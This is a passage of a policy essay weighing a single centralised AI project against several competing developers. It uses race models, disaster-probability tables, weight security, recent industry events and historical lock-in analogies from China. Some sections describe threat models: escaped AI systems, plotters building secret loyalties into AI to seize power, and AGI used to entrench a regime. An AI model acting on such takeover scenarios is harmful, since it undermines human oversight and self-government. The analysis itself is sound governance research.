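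4. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* measures enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses the same safety level, and the chance of disaster is

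1 − *μ* / (*en*)

or zero if *μ* is at least as large as *en*. More teams and more enmity make disaster likelier. A larger *μ* makes it less likely, because skill then matters more and cutting corners gains a team less.

The table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* is 2, meaning the largest possible difference in skill counts twice as much as abandoning all precautions.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
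|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 per cent | 60 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Only its own | 33 per cent | 67 per cent | 44 per cent |
| Everyone's | 42 per cent | 67 per cent | 45 per cent |

More information raises the risk because teams can then tell when a race is close enough for cutting corners to help them win, something teams that know nothing can't do. If all the teams know how far ahead or behind they are, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows, setting its safety level at its lead divided by *e*, the enmity between teams. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival (*e* = 1) chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

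Adding teams can lower the chance of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. When *μ* is 5 and *e* is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

We can't tell from the model whether a real monopoly would be careful. In this model, a team with no rivals gains nothing from haste, so it would choose complete safety. A real monopoly could still be overconfident or badly run, or its government could tell it to hurry.

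### When rivals can respond

The teams in that model choose once and can't react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any moment, and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In its model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

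If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, but self-interest can keep both firms from going faster than safety research. At levels of danger in between, either outcome is possible. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 20 per cent a year when they race at full speed, and safety research advances at half that speed. Keeping pace with safety research lowers their profit growth by 10 percentage points, so both do better by slowing down together if racing carries an effective disaster risk of more than 10 per cent a year.

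Secrecy makes this restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress for several months can build a lead before its rival reacts. Knowing how close a rival is can therefore help if each firm can check that the other is holding back, though it can be dangerous if a firm's only response is to cut corners.

In the simple race game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants considered their opponents' last moves, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The game can't reproduce the pressures on a company, but an industry with several developers will always have some that are behind.

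Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much the number of developers matters. The model begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab gains from arriving early but bears only part of the danger it creates. It will accept another month's delay only if that lowers the cumulative hazard by at least

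*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. On this scale, a total hazard of 0.69 means an even chance of catastrophe. With Gan's values, three competing labs each demand a reduction of about 0.083 for a month's delay. A lab with no rivals would demand only 0.0025, the same as three labs under a common rule.

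| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two competing labs | 28 months | 53 per cent |
| Three competing labs | 18 months | 75 per cent |
| Four or five competing labs | 15 months | 81 per cent |
| Three labs under a common rule | 69 months | 6 per cent |

The 75 per cent is an assumption that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then fitted the model so that three labs would race at the speed in that scenario. If the starting risk is 25 per cent, a common rule still lowers it to about 4 per cent. The case for slowing down therefore holds even if the danger is much lower, though the benefit is smaller. Gan's result also supports coordination more than merger, because three separate labs do as well as one if a rule binds them all.

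### Five chances of disaster

Even without a race, several projects have more chances than one to make a fatal mistake. Some critics of a divided industry compare each new AI to a ball drawn from an urn that contains a few lethal ones. If five independent projects each have a 5 per cent risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 22.6 per cent.

But rivals might contain some failures, for instance by using their own AI to find and shut down copies of an escaped system. If they can contain half of them, each project's chance of an uncontained disaster falls to 2.5 per cent, and the chance of at least one across all the projects falls to 11.9 per cent. They would have to contain about 80 per cent of failures for several projects to be as safe as a single project with a 5 per cent risk.

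| Arrangement | Chance of at least one uncontained disaster |
|---|---|
| One project with a 5 per cent risk | 5 per cent |
| Five independent projects at 5 per cent each | 22.6 per cent |
| The same five, if rivals contain half of the failures | 11.9 per cent |
| Five at 5 per cent, with half the risk from a flaw they all share | 14.4 per cent |
| Five at 5 per cent, with all the risk from a shared flaw | 5 per cent |
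| Five racing projects at 10 per cent each | 41 per cent |
| One careless project | 15 per cent, if that is its risk |

The projects probably wouldn't fail independently of one another. AI developers hire one another's researchers, read many of the same papers and use similar training methods, so a flaw in one company's models may be in every company's models. Shared flaws lower the chance that at least one project fails, because five projects with the same flaw are no more likely to produce a failure than one. But they also make a failure much harder to contain, because the rivals' AI would be failing in the same way at the same time.

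The last row shows how much the risk from a single project depends on how well it is run. A project that missed warnings because no outsider could check its work might have a 15 per cent risk. It would be more dangerous than five careful projects that could contain half of one another's failures, but safer than five that could contain none. If it failed, nobody else would have comparable AI with which to respond, much as the fall of a Chinese dynasty could bring down order across the whole country.

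The calculation is based on the number of organisations, but much of the danger may come from training and using each new model. A monopoly that trained five systems in a row, each with a 5 per cent risk, would also have a 22.6 per cent chance of disaster. Merging five projects therefore reduces the risk only if the merged project trains fewer dangerous systems or learns enough from each one to make the next safer. Both are plausible, because rivals now duplicate much of one another's work, but a merger wouldn't guarantee either.

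Whether rivals could contain one developer's failure depends on the kind of disaster. They might stop a system that spread slowly through computer networks, but could do little about an engineered virus that was already infecting people. Gan assumes that a catastrophe at one firm ruins them all, as do Fudenberg and Koh, so their models leave out the main safety advantage of having several developers.

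### Would a western merger calm the race with China?

In Forethought's note on a single western project, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson expect a merger to reduce racing within the West, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still race one another, and regulation could restrain separate companies without merging them.

They find the effect on China harder to predict. Pooling western computing power could lengthen the American lead, which would let the US pause for longer at the most dangerous stage. But China might merge its own developers in response, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Bureaucracy could also slow the western project. And a government that had merged its companies to beat China would find it politically harder to stop when stopping mattered most.

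Some critics of the note think a slower project would be a benefit. One compares AI to fusion power, which many groups were studying in the 1960s, and argues that progress slowed badly once one approach got most of the funding. Another replies that fusion was too hard for the materials and electronics of the time, and that this difficulty caused the centralisation. Other critics worry that a president could appoint someone to run the project who didn't understand or care about the dangers.

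Hadshar and Davidson worry more about concentrated power than about misaligned AI. They put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 per cent, which they acknowledge is lower than many estimates, and they haven't modelled how the two dangers trade off. A reader who thinks such a catastrophe is much more likely could accept most of their reasoning and still prefer one project.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether states need to race. Advocates of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. The paper lowers two of the payoffs. The table shows what your country would gain.

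| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3 | 0 |
| You race, according to advocates | 4 | 2 |
| You race, after the revision | 3 | 1 |

Racing against a country that holds back is worth less than advocates claim, because the winner may not gain lasting control. The loser could steal the winner's model or sabotage its data centres, and a small lead may not bring military dominance. A race between two countries is also more dangerous than advocates admit, partly because it undermines safety research. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models. Many safety tests are also of little use unless somebody can stop development when a model fails.

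Even after the revision, racing never scores worse than holding back. The argument therefore works only if restraint by one country makes restraint by the other more likely. If your rival is certain to race when you do, racing is worth 1, and holding back is worth more if the chance that your rival will hold back too is greater than one in three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the payoffs only as a ranking, so the one-in-three figure illustrates the logic and shouldn't guide a government.

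It therefore matters whether China is racing, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and think American companies and officials have done most to spread the idea of a race. They also cite Washington's decision to let China buy some powerful Nvidia chips as a sign that the US has not consistently raced either, though that evidence has been weaker since the US tightened its chip rules in November. If China is still holding back, an openly national American project could persuade it to start. The project would also bring the two older dangers that Rendall and colleagues describe, losing the race and provoking a war, in addition to the danger of losing control over AI.

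Giving up safety rules to gain a lead would also be unwise if the lead soon disappeared. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine per cent to two in 13 months. China is now seven or eight months behind, so this argument is less persuasive than it was in 2025.

### Guarding the weights

A stolen model can undo any lead and put dangerous abilities in the hands of people with no interest in safety. A single project would leave thieves fewer security systems to break into, and the government would probably help protect it. But Hadshar and Davidson expect it to attract more serious attacks, and sooner. A large enough project could also have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones combined. Hadshar and Davidson think the government could instead impose strict security on all the companies.

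Critics reply that a thief only has to steal from the least secure company. If each of five companies had an independent 10 per cent chance of losing its weights in a given year, the chance of at least one loss would be 41 per cent. A single project would have to be about four times as likely as each company to lose its weights to match that risk. The calculation somewhat exaggerates the advantage of a single project, because the company with the weakest security may not have the most dangerous model.

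Another critic objects to comparing the two arrangements on the same date. A merged project with more computing power might reach dangerous capabilities earlier, before anyone had finished building its defences. If the merger slowed development instead, the project would have more time to prepare.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale on which only the top level can withstand a determined attack by a major state. In 2025, experts generally put AI companies at level two or three. Hadshar and Davidson therefore think centralising is more likely to keep model weights from criminals and smaller states than from China, which has the skill and a strong motive to steal them.

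### The danger of secrecy

The measures that protect a model from spies can also hide it from people who might notice that it is unsafe. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, argued in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that a small group working in secret would be more likely to lose control of its AI. Only a few insiders could study the most advanced systems. They might be too ready to believe that their own methods worked, and scientists elsewhere would be unable to see and correct their mistakes.

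This is a strong objection to the most secretive designs for a single project, such as MAGIC. But Kokotajlo's warning also covers private companies that use their best models internally without telling anyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that racing encourages secrecy, because developers don't want competitors to copy their ideas. Merging the companies would remove that reason for secrecy, but the fear of foreign spies would remain.

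Developers can keep weights secret while letting outsiders examine the evidence that a model is safe. In Gan's model, if every lab also published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. In practice, companies would be tempted to delay publication, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

### Six weeks at Anthropic

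In November 2026 Anthropic, a leading developer, slowed down without a monopoly or a treaty. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed training its next model, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, and Anthropic is using the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. In a statement quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision and calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

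The simplest racing models would not predict Anthropic's delay, because in them a company with close rivals has every reason to keep going. But the delay may have little effect on the frontier as a whole, since Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research and its decision doesn't bind any other developer. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

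Gan's model also suggests that one lab can't reduce the risk much by slowing down alone. If one of the three labs slowed to the coordinated pace, the other two would cut the share of computing power they spend on research from 50 per cent to 35. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 per cent to 57, only about a quarter of the reduction from a common rule. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that Amodei himself wants the law to set a speed limit.

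A single project that paused for six weeks would delay the frontier by much more than three days, because nobody else could legally overtake it. This is the best safety argument for centralising. But the forecast doesn't measure every benefit the delay might have. If Anthropic's next model is better aligned and harder to steal, the six weeks will have been useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon.

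### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Having several developers should also protect people who warn of danger, much as dissenters in Europe could sometimes find safety by crossing a border. A researcher who falls out with one company can work for another, and outside evaluators can hear concerns that managers would rather keep within the company. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 tested both protections.

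OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

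The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluation group. He said talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. If OpenAI is right, it was enforcing confidentiality rules that any developer needs, including a single project. If the researchers are right, OpenAI dismissed them for being in contact with an outside evaluator, and having rival companies did not deter it.

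Either way, the three could speak publicly and look for similar work elsewhere. Under a worldwide monopoly, no other employer would be building frontier AI, and secrecy laws might stop them from speaking. But a job at a rival would not let them keep examining OpenAI's models. Pierre Bayle could attack Louis XIV from Rotterdam because the persecution he wrote about was visible to everyone, whereas a safety researcher who leaves an AI company loses access to most of the evidence. An evaluator with a legal right to inspect the models and question the staff could keep that access, whether there was one developer or several.

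## Does one project or many carry the greater risk of lock-in?

AI developers could avoid every accident and still leave the world with rulers or values that nobody could replace. Opponents of a single project fear this outcome because the project would have no rival to resist it. But competing projects could cause lock-in too. Competition might eliminate every way of life except the most competitive one, or a few governments might become so secure that none of them could fall.

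### From a hundred schools to one

William MacAskill takes an example of lock-in from ancient China in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). From about the sixth century BCE, thinkers travelled between rival courts and advised rulers on how to live and govern. Historians call this period the Hundred Schools of Thought. Confucians taught that order depended on family duty, ritual and rulers who set a good example. Mohists wanted people to care about everyone impartially and avoid luxury. Daoists distrusted ambition and interfering governments. Legalists told rulers to rely on strict laws, rewards and punishments.

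Qin, which had adopted many Legalist policies, conquered its last rival in 221 BCE. Eight years later its chancellor, Li Si, proposed that officials burn privately owned copies of the classics of poetry and history, along with the writings of the philosophical schools. By the traditional account, the First Emperor also had more than 460 scholars killed. His dynasty collapsed in 206 BCE. Under the Han, Confucianism became the official philosophy, and it kept that position, with interruptions, until the last dynasty fell in 1912.

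MacAskill compares Chinese thought in the age of the Hundred Schools to molten glass that could still take many shapes. He thinks the world's values are similarly malleable now, and that AGI could lock them in. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), an essay on the blog Crooked Timber, objects that he offers no way to measure how open to change a society is. It also points out that he elsewhere describes the modern world as having a single global culture, which suggests that many of its values are already fixed.

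### What specialists dispute

MacAskill himself corrects parts of the familiar story in the end notes to *What We Owe The Future*. There were far fewer than a hundred schools, and perhaps only the Confucians and Mohists taught students systematically. The schools also borrowed from one another. The Legalists did not see themselves as a group, and later scholars gave them the name.

The burning probably destroyed less than its reputation suggests. Li Si exempted books on medicine, divination and farming, and let court scholars keep copies of the forbidden texts. Writers under the Qin and early Han kept quoting the classics, which would have been hard if the books had vanished. Histories of the conquered states suffered most, although the rebels who burned the Qin palaces may have destroyed some of the last copies.

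The killing of the scholars is less certain. The story comes from Sima Qian, a Han court historian who wrote about a century later and had reason to discredit the previous dynasty. The word he used meant "killed", though later readers took it to mean that the emperor buried the scholars alive. MacAskill accepts that executions took place, but some historians doubt it because no earlier text mentions them.

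Short retellings also leave out that Confucianism took time to prevail. In *what is value lock in youtube video*, it becomes the popular ideology when the Qin dynasty ends, but the early Han court preferred a mixture of Daoist beliefs and Legalist policies, with Confucian ritual to make them respectable. According to one Han history, a Confucian named Yuan Gu insulted a Daoist classic in front of the empress dowager and ended up in a pigpen, where he had to fight a boar.

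Historians long credited Emperor Wu, who reigned from 141 to 87 BCE, with making Confucianism the state doctrine. Liang Cai challenged this, finding that only 6 of the 77 high officials she could identify under Wu were Confucians, compared with 24 of 74 under his next three successors. She traces the change to a witchcraft scandal in 91 BCE, which destroyed many of the noble families that had held the highest offices. Her count is open to question, because she identified Confucians differently before and after the scandal, and too little is known about many officials to classify them. But even by her figures, about two-thirds of the later officials were not Confucians.

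The victory was also incomplete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legalism in Chinese Philosophy*, Legalism lost prestige from the Han dynasty onwards and few of its texts survived intact. But rulers kept many of its methods of government, and Buddhism and Daoism remained important in private life.

These corrections weaken the idea that a conqueror can choose a society's values and lock them in. The regime that tried hardest to impose its philosophy lasted 15 years, and a different philosophy prevailed more than a century later with the help of a palace scandal. But the corrections support MacAskill's more general claim that a contingent event can have effects that last for two thousand years.

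China's divided period also produced the belief in a unified empire that helped to end the division. In *Envisioning Eternal Empire*, the historian Yuri Pines argues that the competing thinkers of the time agreed on more than their quarrels suggest. Many of them put the good of "All-under-Heaven" above that of any one state, and came to see the separate states as illegitimate. Competition between schools did not persuade them that competition was good. Even the Mohists, who lost, wanted an emperor to decide what was right and everyone else to agree with him. Pines thinks the appeal of a unified empire helped it revive after each collapse.

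### Why dynasties ended

The First Emperor sent men to find a drug that would make him immortal, but he died in 210 BCE. His chancellor and a palace eunuch hid the death, forged an order that drove his eldest son to suicide, and put a weaker son on the throne. Rebellion broke out the next year.

Later dynasties fell to some combination of rebels, invaders and their own officials. The Tang never fully regained control of their generals after An Lushan's revolt, and one of them deposed the last Tang emperor in 907. The Mongols conquered the Song. In 1644 rebels took Beijing, and a Ming commander let the Manchus through the Great Wall to fight them. The Manchus stayed and ruled China as the Qing. When soldiers mutinied against the Qing in 1911, most provinces declared independence. The court recalled a general to save it, but he arranged the emperor's abdication. Slow communications, droughts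 and floods made these crises worse.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that a government with AGI could protect itself from most of these dangers. They define lock-in as a change after which far fewer outcomes remain possible. A society could therefore keep changing after lock-in, even though an earlier event had settled where it would end up. MacAskill summarises their method in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

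1. The government trains an AGI to understand a constitution, however complicated, and to enforce it.
2. It puts the AGI in charge of soldiers and police, or designs all military and police AI to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building AI that doesn't.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single attack can destroy them all.
4. It regularly loads an original copy to check that the versions in use have kept their original goals.

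Death and succession would then matter much less, because the AGI would not age. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his own mind until every member of the Politburo, the police and the army was a copy of him. Robot soldiers would have no reason to mutiny. A government might not need to watch its people, since it could design AI citizens, and perhaps children, to approve of it. Better forecasting would help it prepare for bad harvests, and AI could read reports from every province at once. If people eventually invented nearly everything that could be invented, new technology would also stop upsetting the existing order.

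The method assumes that developers can reliably align an AGI. If they can't, they could lock in goals that nobody chose. A government made up of Stalins might also be unstable, since Stalin killed many of his closest colleagues.

MacAskill likens the fourth step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. But Madison and Hamilton, who wrote most of the *Federalist* essays defending the constitution, disagreed by 1791 about whether it allowed Congress to create a national bank. Although an original copy of an AGI could not recover a meaning that the text never had, it could make an arbitrary interpretation permanent by giving the same answer every time.

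Dynasties faced threats from abroad. The Han fought the Xiongnu nomads, the Tang fought Tibet, and the Ming fought the Mongols and then the Manchus. Foreign countries also sheltered a dynasty's enemies. The revolutionary Sun Yat-sen spent most of the 16 years before 1911 in exile, raising money and organising revolts against the Qing, and he was in the US when the decisive revolt began. AI could help any government deal with its internal enemies, but only a project that controlled the whole world would face no foreign armies and leave its opponents no foreign country to flee to.

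### The odds of lasting a thousand years

Nine dynasties ruled all or most of China at some point between 221 BCE and 1912. By their conventional dates, they lasted about 210 years on average, so a dynasty's risk of falling was roughly 0.5 per cent a year. If a regime faces the same risk *p* every year, its chance of lasting 1,000 years is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. The table gives this chance for a single world regime, and the chance that five independent regimes, each with the same risk, would all last that long.

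| Risk of falling each year | One regime lasts 1,000 years | All five last 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent | 0.7 per cent | Under 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.1 per cent | 37 per cent | 0.7 per cent |
| 0.01 per cent | 90 per cent | 61 per cent |
| 0.001 per cent | 99 per cent | 95 per cent |

A regime with a typical dynasty's risk of falling would have to remove 98 per cent of that risk to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. If it removed 80 per cent, it would still be more likely to fall than to survive that long. A government that had dealt with succession, mutiny and famine could therefore still be fairly fragile if it had dangerous neighbours, which is the best argument for keeping several powers.

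But the advantage of having several powers shrinks as each becomes more secure. At a risk of 0.1 per cent, all five regimes are very unlikely to survive for 1,000 years, while at 0.001 per cent they almost certainly will. Five permanent regimes would offer little hope of change, but they might still be better than one, since they could have different values and at least one might be tolerable.

The calculation treats the risk as constant, but a ruler can use a period of safety to prepare for a longer one. MacAskill calls this reaching lock-in escape velocity. A world government secure for 10 years might use them to make itself secure for the next 20, and then for the 40 after that. If it had a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each period, it would have a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods, or 10,230 years. If every period lasted 10 years, it would have the same chance of surviving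 only a century. The decisive moment could therefore come long before anyone had the technology to rule forever.

These odds apply to regimes, but values can outlive the regimes that adopted them. Confucian government survived the fall of the Han, the Tang and the Song, and the Mongols and Manchus used it too. It is harder to show whether Confucian values still shape behaviour today. MacAskill's notes to What We Owe The Future cite an international survey in which people in countries with a Confucian heritage give similar answers, but he calls the evidence suggestive and inconclusive. He also left out some striking studies of how long cultural effects last, because a review he commissioned made him doubt their methods.

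### One centre of power

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively argue against merging western developers because doing so could concentrate power dangerously. A single project would have more resources than any of the developers merged into it, and if it kept its best models to itself, everyone else would have weaker AI than if companies were competing to supply them. It would also be closer to the US government than several companies could be, because there is only one president and officials have limited time. The project and the government could then become a single centre of power, when they might otherwise have restrained each other.

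Rules could reduce the danger by requiring the project to share its models with private companies and legally barring it from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But Forethought argues that such rules would be weaker than competition. Competing companies lose customers to their rivals if they keep their best models to themselves, whereas a monopoly could ignore a rule about sharing unless somebody was strong enough to enforce it.

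A coup is the most direct route from a monopoly to lock-in. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) describes research on how a small group could use AI to seize power. The group might train AI to obey one leader, build a secret loyalty into systems that other people rely on, or keep the most useful military and hacking abilities for itself. With several projects, experts at rival developers might expose a secret loyalty, and a government can buy its military AI from more than one developer.

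Suppose plotters have an independent 10 per cent chance of gaining secret control of each project. With one project, they have a 10 per cent chance of controlling all frontier AI. With five, the chance that they capture at least one rises to 41 per cent, but the chance that they capture all five falls to 1 in 100,000. The lower chance of total capture matters only if the other projects could resist a captured one, which they might not be able to do if it had a large lead.

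Some critics object even to a monopoly run by well-meaning people. They argue that everyone else would live at its mercy, much as a slave remains a slave under a kind master. They also think that power corrupts people partly by removing their need to get along with others of similar strength, and that a project that might control the world would attract the people who most wanted to control it. A coalition of governments would ease these worries, but it might still lack its citizens' consent if events moved too quickly.

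A dictator's values would also be unlikely to improve. MacAskill expects that people who win absolute power are more likely than others to be cruel or narcissistic, and a dictator never has to listen to anyone who disagrees. Luke Kemp thinks such rulers tend to bring down their own states, but an AGI that could anticipate their mistakes would make such a collapse less likely.

How much this counts against centralising depends on what would happen otherwise. MacAskill expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than the rest anyway if AI rapidly improves itself. A project shared by several democracies could then spread power more widely than a race that the US won alone. He accepts in Forethought's essay on improving the future that plans for a single project increase the risk of autocracy, but he sees promise in a coalition of democracies, a fully global project, or a leading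 country that divides power among several companies at home. The concentrated-power argument is therefore stronger against merging the American companies under one president than against a project that several governments really control.

### Lock-in without a monopoly

North Korea shows that a regime can entrench itself even in a world of nearly 200 states. The Kim family has ruled since 1948 and survived a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people. More than 30,000 North Koreans have escaped to the South, which is visibly richer and freer. Rival states have helped those who escaped but have not brought down the government. North Korea's nuclear weapons now make an invasion too dangerous, and China has preferred that the regime survive.

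AI could make this kind of security more common. Forethought's essay on path-dependence discusses defence-dominance, where holding territory is much easier than conquering it. Castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage, because attackers eventually found ways to overcome them. If defenders still had the advantage when invention ended, the balance of power at that moment could last indefinitely. Autocracies that had survived until then would no longer need to fear their neighbours.

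The distribution of power at that point could extend beyond Earth. MacAskill thinks settlers might be able to defend a star system against almost any attacker. If countries could keep whatever they reached first, those with the most power when settlement began would own most of the resources anyone would ever use.

Separate governments could also bind one another with AGI. Two countries could agree on a treaty, design all their military and police AI to enforce it, and inspect each other's systems to confirm this. MacAskill sees advantages in this, since it could prevent wars neither side wanted. But autocrats could bind themselves in the same way to return each other's dissidents. Several states would then offer dissidents no more refuge than one, just as Venice's independence did not protect Giordano Bruno.

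Counting companies can be equally misleading. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can outvote all the other shareholders combined. If five developers each answered to a different person, only five people would control frontier AI. Their companies could check one another, but other shareholders and staff would have little influence within them.

Competition can also remove choices without anybody intending it. Suppose one group's values lead it to grow 1 per cent a year faster than everyone else, perhaps because it spends less on leisure and care for the old. If it starts with 1 per cent of the world's wealth, it will have 99 per cent after about 920 years. If AI lets it grow 30 per cent a year faster, the same change takes 35 years. Values can win this way without being good for anyone, as long as they help their holders grow or defeat others.

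Ordinary people might lose their influence in a similar way. Medieval kings called assemblies because they needed their subjects' money, and modern governments still depend on people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI did most of the work and fighting, rulers would have less reason to listen to them. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe this danger in their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. A single project could cause it too, but competition makes it harder to avoid. A company that requires human approval for every important decision may lose business to one that lets its AI decide, while a monopoly could choose to keep people in charge without that risk.

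### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), argues that MacAskill conflates two processes. In one, an immortal power with fixed values takes over the world. In the other, competition gradually selects the values that spread best, without anyone taking over. Hanson doubts the first, because cities, clubs and companies can last indefinitely, yet their values change. Software can be copied perfectly, but people keep altering it, and old programs stop working. He thinks a permanent takeover would require one AI to improve so suddenly that nobody could respond, which he considers unlikely.

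MacAskill's 2025 essay gives reasons why an AGI's goals might be more stable than a company's, such as regular checks against an original copy. It also argues that escape velocity lets a regime secure itself gradually. But the checks would have to work for a very long time, and no one has tested anything like them.

Hanson's second criticism bears more directly on whether to centralise. MacAskill would like humanity to spend a long time, possibly centuries, debating what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. To prevent the most aggressive cultures from winning in the meantime, he suggests limiting competition between cultures, for example with international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. Hanson replies that an authority strong enough to enforce this would itself be dangerous. He expects values to converge much faster under such an authority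 than under open competition. He also suspects that many people favour limits on competition because they believe they already know the best values and fear those values would lose.

MacAskill calls this tension the lock-in paradox, because people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. A lasting ban on engineered plagues is an easy case, since it would leave people free to disagree about nearly everything else, while a plague that killed everyone would end all debate. A ban on conquest would be similar. But it is difficult to keep the list short, and MacAskill warns that a commitment to a few minimal moral rules could grow into something much more restrictive.

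He also proposes that new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to lapse after 19 years, since he thought the earth belonged to the living. Expiry dates suit questions that nobody yet knows how to answer, such as what rights AI systems should have, but they work badly for bans meant to prevent catastrophe. If governments had to renew a ban every 20 years, with a 95 per cent chance of renewal each time, it would have only an 8 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years.

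A treaty could avoid this by making the ban permanent and giving its enforcers a fixed term. But if the enforcers had the world's only frontier AI, nobody else might be able to make them step down when their term ended.

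## Can control be divided and still coordinated?

Enforcers who held the world's only frontier AI would be hard to remove, so some writers favor keeping several developers or states and binding them with common rules on the most dangerous steps. The history of China and Europe suggests judging such an arrangement by whether people and member countries can leave it, as Pierre Bayle left France, and whether anybody can stop a dangerous step everywhere, as the Ming court stopped its fleets.

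### Pastures, fisheries and canals

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied what she called polycentric systems, which have several centres of power, none of which can command the others. When she compared American police forces in the 1970s, she found that small and medium-sized forces usually handled patrols at least as well as large ones, but that it made sense for many of them to share a crime laboratory.

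Ostrom later studied shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems. The ecologist Garrett Hardin had argued that people who share such resources will ruin them, because a herder who adds a cow keeps all the profit and bears only part of the damage. According to Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, an essay by Alex Chalmers, Ostrom found communities in Switzerland, Spain, Japan and the Philippines that had managed them without state control or private ownership, some for centuries, though many other attempts failed.

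*Governing the Commons* (1990) identified what the lasting arrangements for sharing a resource had in common. Members knew who had a right to use the resource, and they helped make the rules. They watched one another or paid a monitor who answered to them. Penalties started small and rose for repeat offenders. Members could settle disputes easily, and the government let them run their own affairs. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. The official who enforced it kept half the fines.

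Larger systems had several layers. Around Valencia, the farmers on each canal share out the water and check on one another. A tribunal settles disputes between their communities, and it has met outside the cathedral every Thursday for at least five centuries.

Such systems fail when outsiders can join freely, when members can't see what the others are doing, or when a higher authority undermines the rules. At Mawelle in Sri Lanka, fishers took turns casting large nets from the beach, and the law limited the number of nets. Politicians kept officials from enforcing the limit, and the fishers ended up with far more nets than they could use profitably.

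Frontier AI has few developers, which should make agreement easier. But a company can't see a rival's training run the way a farmer can see his neighbour open a sluice. Small penalties also work only when one offence does limited harm. A farmer who takes water on the wrong night can pay a fine and go back to obeying the rules, but no fine would undo the release of an AI that nobody could control.

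### Institutions and software

Chalmers wants several centres of power, but thinks decentralisation fails without institutions to hold it together. He criticises campaigners who would replace corporate AI with small, community-owned models for not explaining which communities count, or how to stop an organised minority from dominating the meetings. Somebody would still have to pay for the computers, set technical standards and settle disputes.

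He would rather let existing institutions each govern part of how people use AI. A medical licensing body could refuse to certify practices that rely on unsafe tools, and an insurer could charge those practices more. Cancer doctors learn how well an AI works by using it, so a central regulator can't have that knowledge in advance. One reader replied that professionals may also reject a tool to protect their jobs, as taxi drivers might if a city let them judge driverless cars.

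These checks apply mainly to the use of AI. Chalmers accepts that states must act to protect model weights and set limits on dangerous capabilities, and that a few companies would still build the strongest models even with his institutions in place.

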